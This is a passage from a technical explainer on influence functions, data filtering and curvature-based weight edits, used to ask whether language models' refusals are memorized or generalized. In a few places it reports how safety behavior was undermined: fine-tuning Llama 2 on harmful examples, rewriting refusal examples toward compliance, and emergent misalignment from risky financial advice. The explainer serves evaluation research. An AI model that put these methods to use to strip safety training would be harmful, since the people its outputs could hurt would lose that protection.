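The factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient as the model becomes more certain. At $p = 0.99$, the gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds loss on the right. Influence multiplies a gradient from the completion by a gradient from the training passage, so if the model is 99% certain of the same words in both, the product shrinks ten-thousandfold.

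Yu and colleagues did not study the Tolstoy line, but it is short and famous, and the model was probably almost certain of it, so another copy would have changed the model's prediction very little. Counterfactual memorization is low for much-repeated text for a similar reason. The content of the top-ranked passages was a better guide to memorization than their scores, because for both quotations they contained the quotation itself.

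High scores can also mislead. In the smallest model, a passage that just repeated the word "paper" had an influence of 0.910 on a plan for manufacturing paperclips. A passage about the band Nickelback scored 2.570 for a joke response about Canada's prime minister that mentioned the band. Each passage shared some words with the response but was otherwise nothing like it.

### Whether the scores predict the effect of deletion

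Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, after which the model complied with about 90% of new harmful requests. They then checked whether the example that each influence-function method ranked as most influential for a harmful response was one of the 20. When half the data was harmful, the methods were right at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded 98% of the time.

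Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the weak link between changes in weights and changes in behavior. They tested LiSSA and two methods that need less compute, but not EK-FAC, so their results don't directly refute those of Grosse and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a model they had fine-tuned on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the correct document first 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, only 45% of the correct documents appeared in its top 50. Comparing internal representations, which had worked well for Llama 2, did poorly throughout.

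They traced much of the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a document, which dilutes the evidence for a fact because only a few tokens contain it. Replacing the usual loss with the log-odds version and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

The strictest test of an influence score would be to delete one example, retrain with many random seeds, and compare the average change with the prediction. Since training noise usually hides the effect of one example, researchers tend to remove groups instead. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest for a set of real facts and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal size, accuracy on those facts fell by 30%, or by 46% with both of their corrections. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used another check on a small model. They retrained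 it on random subsets of the data and correlated the results with the sum of the influence scores for each subset. Their method can score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights, but this kind of retraining is rarely practical at that size.

Deletion has worked much less well for general habits than for facts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models, deleting 2.5% of the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had large effects in the intended direction, larger than those of rewriting random examples.

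Safety refusals showed the same contrast. On HarmBench, a standard refusal test, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples estimated to support refusal most gave 0.825, compared with 0.806 for random examples. Rewriting them to favor compliance lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. The examples selected by influence were evidently relevant, but other training data could make up for their absence. Rewriting is also a stronger perturbation than deletion because it adds evidence for the opposite behavior.

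In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits of a chat model by deleting the fine-tuning documents that seemed most responsible. They ranked 25,000 documents with EK-FAC and several other methods, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting random documents. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less.

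The habits may have come from earlier training. Fine-tuning the same base model on coding problems alone also brought out most of them, which suggests that the model already had them and that almost any chat-style training would elicit them. If so, they survived deletion because the researchers deleted documents from a later stage of training. The exception was refusal, which did not increase after training on coding problems alone and decreased when the researchers deleted the documents that seemed responsible. The best rankings of documents to delete came from an AI judge that read them and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

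Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a behavior with a known source. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area also misbehaves in others. After training, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Deleting a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting the half that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it only to 12.2%, although that half contained 71% of the risky examples. Another method, based on the model's internal activity, selected only 68% of the risky examples but reduced misalignment to 6.1%, so EK-FAC may have missed the examples that contributed most to the misalignment. The AI judge selected 97% of the risky examples, and deleting its selection eliminated the misalignment.

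### Influence changes during training

A score calculated from the final weights may miss an example's effect earlier in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow during the first stage, since both are animals, but made the sparrow harder to learn during the second. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern, so a leave-one-out test supported the influence estimates in this small case.

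To measure influence at any point in training, they used a Bayesian version that needs no Hessian:

$$I_f(z) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z, w),\, f(w)\big).$$

One way to estimate influence is to sample many settings of the weights $w$ near the current ones and check whether those with a lower loss on the example also have a higher $f$. Lee and colleagues found that leaving out an example only while its estimated influence peaked had a larger effect than leaving it out at other times. They also found that influence in language models changed suddenly at points that matched known stages of learning.

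An example could therefore be essential for a model to develop a behavior, yet have almost no influence by the end of training. For instance, a safety dialogue that first taught a model to refuse might look irrelevant after thousands of later dialogues had reinforced refusal.

### Attributing a concept instead of a string

The usual calculation explains one particular string of words, which favors training texts with the same words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the string with a concept. They take a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, and set

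$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta),$$

where $a(x;\theta)$ is the model's activity at one layer on a test input $x$. The rest of the influence formula is the same.

For a fine-tuned model's response to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the malicious half of the training set.

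The researchers also deleted the top-ranked examples and retrained. On four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, both methods reduced misalignment, but Concept Influence reduced it more than ordinary influence functions did. Ordinary influence functions worked better here than in Rosser and Lee's experiments, perhaps because the datasets and models differed. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each text activates the direction $v$, was 20 times faster. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they differed.

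The advantage for an evaluator studying refusals is that $v$ could represent recognizing harm, whereas an ordinary query would represent a particular apology. But someone has to find that direction first, and one derived from apologetic refusals might track the apology. The calculation would then explain the apology instead of the recognition of harm.

### Reading concentrated and diffuse influence

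Concentrated influence is good evidence of recitation when the top-ranked passages contain the output or something close to it. An evaluator who finds this for a refusal can confirm that it was recited by deleting those passages and repeating the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. If the passages don't resemble the output, the concentration may only reflect a few shared words. It may also come from a rare example from which the model learned something useful, like the one-off photographs in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

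Diffuse influence is harder to interpret. A general rule learned from many varied examples would produce it, but so would a passage repeated in thousands of documents or a habit from an earlier stage of training. It could also mean that the method failed to find the real sources.

Repetition is the easiest of these to check because the formula is linear, so the evaluator can add up the scores of near-identical passages. If 1,000 copies of the Tolstoy line each had an influence of 0.009, their total would be 9, and deleting them all would make the completion about 8,000 times less likely. This could be an underestimate, because as copies were removed, the model would assign the line a lower probability, and each remaining copy would have more influence than its original score.

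## Removing all direct evidence for a behavior

Deleting one example, or even the most influential tenth of a dataset, leaves other examples that could teach the same behavior. A stronger test is to delete every training example that shows the behavior, retrain the model, and check whether the behavior still appears. Suppose a developer removes every dialogue in which an assistant refuses to help make a weapon. If the retrained model still refuses such requests, it can't be reciting those dialogues.

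Most experiments of this kind concern grammar, because a program can often find the sentences that follow a given rule. Those sentences are direct evidence for the rule, while related sentences from which a learner could infer it are indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains the difference using subjects that contain a prepositional phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are missing". A model that never trains on such subjects might still train on "The keys are missing", which shows that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, and on "She lost the keys to the cabinet", which shows that "keys" is the main noun of the longer phrase. Together these are enough to infer that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are".

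The experiment has four steps:

1. Define the property and write a filter that finds every training sentence with it.
2. Delete those sentences.
3. Train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same.
4. Compare the two models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, so that only one is correct.

A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence $s^+$ a higher probability than the incorrect sentence $s^-$. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, attribute a pair to the deleted data when

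$$\log p_{\text{full}}(s^+) > \log p_{\text{full}}(s^-) \quad\text{and}\quad \log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^+) \le \log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^-).$$

### Rules learned without examples

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found only 2,448 instances of this construction in a training set of 100 million tokens, or about 0.02% of its utterances. They tested models on new instances, and a model passed only if it preferred the correct phrase to four corrupted versions. The pass rate by chance would be 6.25%. Models trained on the full set passed 70% of the time, and models trained without the 2,448 instances passed 47% of the time.

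Misra and Mahowald checked whether their filter had missed many instances and whether the models could learn any odd word order equally well, since the result would mean little if either were true. The filter caught 17 of 18 instances identified by hand. They also added 300 scrambled phrases to the training data to imitate a filter that had missed that many instances, and their conclusions did not change. When they replaced all the real instances with a word order that English doesn't allow, as in "ninety whopping a pages", the models passed only 37% of tests on that order despite training on it. The rest of English evidently helps models learn the real construction but not the invented one.

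Some of the support came from phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. Deleting these as well made new instances of the construction 36.5% less likely on average, while deleting the same amount of other text had a much smaller effect. But models that had trained on direct evidence, such as "a beautiful five days", did not depend much on the related phrases. The filtered models therefore show what a model can learn from the remaining text, which may differ from what the original model relied on.

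Patil and colleagues introduced this method for a wider range of grammar in 2024, filtering out direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time. The effects were generally modest, according to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

An experiment that added evidence instead of deleting it gave a less favorable result. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, put invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and tested whether small models learned how to use them. For example, they checked whether a model had learned that an invented name was feminine by testing whether it preferred "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" after that name. Each model had trained on the correct test sentence, on sentences with the same structure but different words ("is painting herself"),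 or on sentences with a different structure ("judges her work"). For some of the seven kinds of grammar tested, models did not learn the right answer even from 100 sentences with the same structure and different words. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped. The models did learn from the test sentences themselves, but that could be simple recall.

These results don't directly contradict each other. Misra and Mahowald tested a pattern made of familiar words that appeared in many other contexts, while Oba and colleagues tested the properties of a new word that appeared only in the planted sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the filtered models in earlier studies may have scored above chance because of leftover associations between neighboring words. The simplest version of this explanation looks unlikely for "a beautiful five days", because models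 that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0% on the same test.

### A larger test of rules and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues used up to 5.6 billion training tokens, about 50 times as many as the earlier filtering studies, and tested facts as well as grammar. Their grammar tests covered:

- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore");
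- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself");
- wh-islands, which restrict how question words can separate from their nouns ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?");
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars").

A model counted as knowing a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, if it ranked the right answer above all other candidates in three wordings. The researchers tested 601 facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact that the full model knew, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. This removed 0.61% of the training sentences.

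The results for the largest models were:

| Behavior | Full model | Filtered model | Correct items lost | Items gained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 86 | 1 | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 750 | 103 | 50% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 587 | 49 | 50% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 981 | 1 | 50% |
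| Facts | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 113 | 30 | 0.1% |

Accuracy fell by 32 points for negative polarity items and 14.2 for wh-islands, but only 3.7 for facts. The researchers conclude that filtering affects facts much less. But the filtered model lost 46% of the facts that the full model knew. The overall drop was small because the filtered model also got 30 other facts right. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, deleting sentences about Warsaw stopped "Warsaw" from outranking "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A second pair of models, trained on Wikipedia, gave a similar result. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, but the filtered model lost 261 of the 659 facts the full model knew and gained 158 others.

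Dividing accuracy after filtering by accuracy before filtering would therefore overstate how much knowledge survived. The ratio is 80% for the 601 facts, but only 54% of the facts the full model recalled were still recalled after filtering.

Comparing facts with the grammar scores may understate how well the facts survived. Random guessing would get about half of the reflexive pairs right, so losing 47% of them is close to losing everything. Guessing at random can't explain the 61 facts that survived. Some may have survived because the model favors a common answer that happens to be correct, and others may come from related facts.

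### Reasons the drops could mislead

The drop for negative polarity items is hard to interpret. Parsing errors made it difficult to find only the grammatical uses, so Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing the words. The filtered model was never trained on "anymore", so it had no chance to apply a general rule to it. The researchers also filtered reflexives by word. These were the two largest drops, and both may reflect missing vocabulary more than a missing rule.

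The size of the drop also depends on how the sentences are scored. A longer sentence usually has a lower total probability, and in these pairs the correct sentence is often longer because it contains the extra word "not". Comparing average probability per token gives 99% before filtering and 91% after, a drop of 8 points instead of 32. But this overstates the filtered model's accuracy, since averaging favors the longer sentence. Per-token scoring also halves the drop for reflexives, to 12.5 points, and makes no difference for wh-islands or quantifiers.

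Other filters missed too much direct evidence. In a check of 100 sentences, the wh-island filter found only 62% of the real instances, and 38% of the sentences it flagged were not real instances. The quantifier filter found 78%, so the remaining direct evidence could explain why that rule survived. A deliberately broad filter reduces this problem. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the filter for reflexives deleted any sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself", whether or not it was real evidence for the rule. It removed only 0.067% of the sentences. But only two of that study's five main constructions had direct evidence that a filter could identify, so the method can't test every rule.

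Filtering also changes the rest of the data, and that change alone can eliminate a rule. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied a model with 11.5 million weights that learned to choose a pronoun from a person's name, even when another pronoun was more common overall. The paper warns that filtering a training set can eliminate a rare rule like this without deleting any example of it. A drop in performance is therefore better evidence that the behavior depended on the deleted examples if deleting the same amount of unrelated text doesn't cause one.

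Finally, Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once. A second model trained on the full data might also have got some of the 52 lost facts wrong, especially since the researchers chose them because the first model had got them right. For reflexives, filtering raised accuracy by 3.6 points at 68 million training tokens, but lowered it by 44.2 points at 1.3 billion and by 25.1 at 5.6 billion. Without repeated runs, it's impossible to know how much of that variation is noise.

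### Removing the documents behind a fact

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did repeat their runs in *Rewriting History*, and found that even identical data in the same order gave different results. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and saved versions from throughout training are public. They started from an early version, changed the documents in the next stretch of training, and reran that stretch five times. They tested facts that the original model had first learned during that stretch.

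Replacing every document that mentioned both entities in a fact lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity prevented the models from learning the facts at all. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when replacing only those that mentioned both. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, which suggests that the larger replacement did not damage the models generally.

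The facts that survived the smaller change may not have come from indirect evidence. The models had already trained for at least 1,500 steps, and documents from those steps could have stated some of these facts. On the other hand, only some of the deleted documents contained enough information to answer the question, so mentioning both entities is a poor guide to whether a document teaches a fact.

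Nadkarni and colleagues also changed a behavior by editing documents. Their models linked pronouns to professions more accurately when the pairing fitted a gender stereotype. Swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions reduced this bias. Like the rewriting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, this doesn't show what deletion alone would do.

### Finding the evidence that remains

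Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences their filters had removed, so they could test whether influence functions would find those sentences in the full model's training data. They took the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, they ranked training sentences by how much more each supported the correct answer than an incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten the filter had removed.

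With K-FAC, the best method for grammar, the proportion was 86% for quantifiers, 51% for negative polarity items, 50% for wh-islands and 30% for reflexives. For facts, the best results were 35% for the models trained on general text and 26% for those trained on Wikipedia. A simple keyword search found the evidence for reflexives perfectly, far better than influence functions did.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences still seemed relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. This fits the finding in *Rewriting History* that documents mentioning just one entity contribute to learning. But high influence scores alone don't prove that these sentences mattered, because the method could have ranked them wrongly.

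Dai and colleagues tested this by deleting such sentences. They trained five models with 67 million weights on Wikipedia and studied the same 15 phenomena as Patil and colleagues. For each phenomenon, they used influence functions to choose the 60,000 most supportive sentences other than the direct evidence, about 2.5% of the data. They retrained without those sentences, or without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. In both cases, they kept the direct evidence in the training data.

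Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to the targeted phenomenon, since deleting the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that models use indirect evidence even when direct evidence is available.

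Some of those sentences may have been direct evidence that the filter missed. For example, the filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns only recognized nouns from a fixed list. "Products" wasn't on the list, so the filter treated "those products" as indirect evidence. The researchers did not check a sample by hand, so the amount of direct evidence the filter missed is unknown.

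For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, deleting 60,000 influential indirect sentences also did more harm than deleting 60,000 direct ones. The comparison is uneven because the indirect sentences were chosen by influence score, while the direct ones were chosen at random, and up to 87% of the direct evidence remained after the deletion.

Dai and colleagues propose using the size of the drop in accuracy to identify behaviors that look well learned but are fragile. Their models got 82% of the pairs right for negative polarity items after "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", yet deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 42 points more than deleting random ones. This suggests that a small part of the data provided most of the support for the behavior. The experiment couldn't show whether the original model could use the rule only in a narrow range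 of sentences, because the test pairs all came from a few templates.

### What survival after filtering shows

Sensitivity to removal shows where a behavior came from, not how widely it applies. People can't use the word "anymore" without having heard it, but once they have heard it often, they can use it in any number of new sentences. Similarly, the full model of Sindlinger and colleagues handled reflexives fairly well in new sentences, but the ability disappeared when they deleted the sentences that contained reflexives. Conversely, a model may retain a fact after the sentences that state it are removed, yet be able to use it to answer only one question.

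Survival after filtering can still be evidence of breadth, unlike survival after deleting one example. Once all the direct evidence is gone, every test of the behavior uses unfamiliar cases. If a model trained without any refusals about weapons still refuses to help make them, it has generalized from something else. This evidence is convincing only if a hand check shows that the filter missed very little, the result holds over several training runs, and the model does better than common answers or surface cues would allow. A control such as Misra and Mahowald's scrambled word order can help rule out surface cues. For refusals, a developer could check that the model doesn't also refuse harmless questions about weapons.

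Even then, the result applies only to the retrained model and to the kind of case that the filter removed. The original model was trained on the refusals about weapons and may have relied on them, just as Misra and Mahowald's models relied less on related phrases when they had direct evidence.

For safety training, researchers would usually delete examples only from the fine-tuning data, because repeating pretraining is expensive. But pretraining text also contains examples of people refusing to help with dangerous things, and it can include transcripts of other chatbots refusing. A model that still refuses after the fine-tuning data is filtered could therefore have learned to do so from direct evidence in the pretraining data, much as most habits of Rosser and Lee's chat models seem to have come from earlier training.

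## Altering the weights

Someone who has a finished model but not its training data can still alter the weights and see which behaviors survive. The crudest way is to add random noise to all the weights, which researchers have also tried on aligned models. Merullo and colleagues instead use loss curvature to choose which parts of the weights to delete, which stops most verbatim recitation and leaves most reasoning intact. If low curvature reliably marked memorized content, an evaluator could delete the low-curvature parts of a chatbot's weights and check whether it still refused dangerous requests.

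### Sharp and flat directions

A direction in weight space is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. Near a minimum of the loss, moving a distance $t$ along a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,t^2.$$

A step of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the loss in a sharp direction with curvature 100, but only 0.005 in a flat direction with curvature 1.

The loss on a single memorized passage should curve sharply along some directions in weight space. Recitation requires an exact sequence of tokens, so a small change to the weights that store it can produce a wrong token and a large loss. Small changes matter less for a broad pattern, because many slightly different settings of the weights capture it about equally well. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did their work, cites earlier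 studies that found high curvature for individual memorized examples.

Merullo and colleagues delete the flattest directions rather than the sharpest, because they average curvature over a large sample of text, which makes the directions used for memorization flatter than the shared ones. Suppose the sample has a thousand passages, and the model has memorized each one along its own private direction, with curvature 100. The other 999 passages don't use that direction, so its average curvature is 100/1,000, or 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of only 1 each time, averages 1. The private direction is therefore a hundred times sharper than the shared one for its own passage, but ten times flatter over the whole sample.

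The argument assumes that different memories use different directions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) state the argument in general form in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*: if the directions are nearly perpendicular, averaging over $|D|$ examples shrinks the curvature along each direction by a factor of about $|D|$.

### The K-FAC calculation

The researchers use K-FAC, the approximation behind the influence scores for large models, to find the flat directions of a large model. Each weight matrix $W$ takes in a list of numbers $a$, called activations, and produces another list. Backpropagation gives $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to the matrix is $g a^\top$.

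The measure of curvature here is the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient when the "correct" next token is a random draw from the model's own predictions. For the usual language-model loss, this equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. Take a direction $u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Its curvature is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2 (v^\top a)^2\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top a)^2\big] = \lambda\mu.$$

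The last step holds when $u$ is an eigenvector of $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. The gradient's components along different eigenvectors of $G$ are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the component along its eigenvector. The same is true of the activations and $A$.

The approximation ignores interactions between layers and treats activations and gradients as independent, though *Steering by Influence* points out that they are not. *CrispEdit* (2026) explains that the approximation saves a great deal of memory. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have 116 million.

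Merullo and colleagues apply the calculation in four steps:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record $a$ and $g$ at the matrices they may edit.
2. They average these records into $A$ and $G$ and find the eigenvectors of both.
3. They rewrite each matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$ with $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$, and assign each component the curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
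4. They keep components from the top of the ranking until these contain a chosen share of the matrix's total curvature, then set the rest to zero.

Keeping most of the curvature can still mean deleting most of the components. Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 5 and 1. The four products are 50, 10, 5 and 1, which total 66. The top component alone contains 76% of the curvature, so a target of 60% keeps only that component and deletes the other three.

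### What the edit removed

The main experiment used the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. The researchers set the target at 60% and edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. Before editing, they had checked that the directions respond differently to memorized and ordinary text. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

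They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, is a supervised method. It learns which individual weights to switch off by raising the loss on known memorized passages, with a penalty for choosing weights the model needs for other text. Singular value truncation uses no data and deletes the components that contribute least to the matrix.

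The researchers tested every method on exact recitation in two ways. The first test used memorized passages from the pretraining data that they had held out from tuning. The second used 512 historical quotations and required the model to produce the last eight tokens of each.

| Method | Pretraining passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
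| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is a model's average uncertainty, expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means the correct next token became about 17% less likely, so the edit did some general damage. The edit's advantage over BalancedSubnet is clearest on the quotations, which differ from the passages BalancedSubnet learned to suppress.

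Some of the memorized text was probably still recoverable. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average stretch of text the edited model reproduced grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some to return if the model trains further.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of unedited performance kept |
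|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions with no source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on logical expressions such as "False or not (True) and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Chance is 50%, so guessing can't explain why logic survived. In mathematics, the edit seems to have mainly damaged calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

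The best evidence that the edit separates memorization from generalization comes from an image classifier, because the researchers controlled what it had to memorize. They gave 10% of its training photographs random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave these photographs their random labels 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and their true labels 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize these objects, but the memorized labels had been overriding that ability.

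### Low curvature can also mean rare use

Language models have no such clean division, and the arithmetic result shows the difficulty, because a model need not have memorized a sum to solve it. Merullo and colleagues suggest that their model either memorized arithmetic problems or relies on narrowly used directions for precise calculation. They also allow that low-curvature directions could contain sophisticated structure that few texts need. Average curvature can't distinguish these possibilities, as we can see by extending the earlier example:

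| What the direction does | Passages that use it, out of 1,000 | Curvature for each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a passage that appears once | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Carries out a general rule that few texts need | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Supports a mechanism that all texts use | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores a passage that appears 20 times | 20 | 100 | 2 |

The edit would delete the rare but general rule along with the single passage, and keep the repeated passage along with the shared mechanism. Repetition is a problem here, as it was for deleting one training example.

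The results for facts fit this account. The edit hardly affected common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, even though neither kind of knowledge is more general than the other. The researchers inferred which types were common from a related model, so the ordering by frequency is approximate. In sample outputs, the edited model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution but could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. Nobody has tested whether repetition accounts for the difference.

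BalancedSubnet cut recitation of pretraining passages to 6%, but accuracy on a test of multistep arithmetic fell only from 29.2% to 27.2%. The K-FAC edit lowered that accuracy to 11.6%. A model can therefore lose much of its recitation with little loss of arithmetic, which is another reason to treat the damage to both under the K-FAC edit as weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

The model's confidence may also affect the ranking, much as it can shrink influence scores. When a model chooses between two tokens and gives one probability $p$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A passage the model recites with near certainty may therefore have little curvature at the model's current weights, even before averaging. The edit would then partly sort behaviors by the model's confidence.

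The choice of layers matters too. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and targets, and used known memorized passages to find settings that suppressed recitation without too much other damage, so the method depends on labels more than it first appears to. A behavior could also survive the edit because it depends mostly on the 29 layers they left alone. Singular value truncation, which doesn't use curvature, did almost as well as K-FAC on the larger model. The two methods may delete similar components, but the researchers did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage with the image classifier, and with a smaller language model on the quotations.

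Bernstein and colleagues examined the layers more closely in small image classifiers, for which they could calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to 50,000 ordinary photographs. In the first layer, keeping only the sharpest 45 or so directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff separated them.

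In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, and the result depended on which photographs they used to measure curvature. When they measured it only on correctly labeled photographs, the sharpest directions across the network mainly supported correct classification. When the sample included wrong labels, the separation disappeared for the network as a whole, although some layers still showed it. An evaluator may therefore need to know which training examples are sound before measuring curvature, and that is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

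They also tested whether each memory uses its own directions, by deleting the nine sharpest directions for one image at a time. Deleting those for a mislabeled photograph barely affected the other mislabeled photographs, as the averaging argument predicts. Deleting those for a noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%, so those memories relied substantially on shared directions.

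Their theory shows how useful knowledge gets lost along with the noise. They analyzed a linear model with $r$ features that predict the answer and $d$ features of pure noise, each with variance 1, fitted to $n$ examples. The direction of a useful feature stands out from the noise only if the feature's variance exceeds

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

With 250 noise features and $n - r = 1{,}000$, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting the flat directions also removes useful features below that threshold, but it can still be worthwhile if enough of the training labels are wrong.

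All this makes the edit hard to interpret for refusals, which Merullo and colleagues did not test. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, so a disposition to refuse them could look flat even if it applied to every kind of danger. If the sample contained thousands of safety dialogues with the same apology, the apology could look sharp. A behavior's curvature may also depend on how developers added it. *CrispEdit* and *CurvDelta* (2026) make changes along low-curvature directions because such changes do little harm to a model's other abilities. If a developer added a broad safety behavior this way, deleting those directions could remove it.

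### The rescaling objection

A more basic objection is that rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the network's behavior. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) made this argument against the older idea that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region of the loss.

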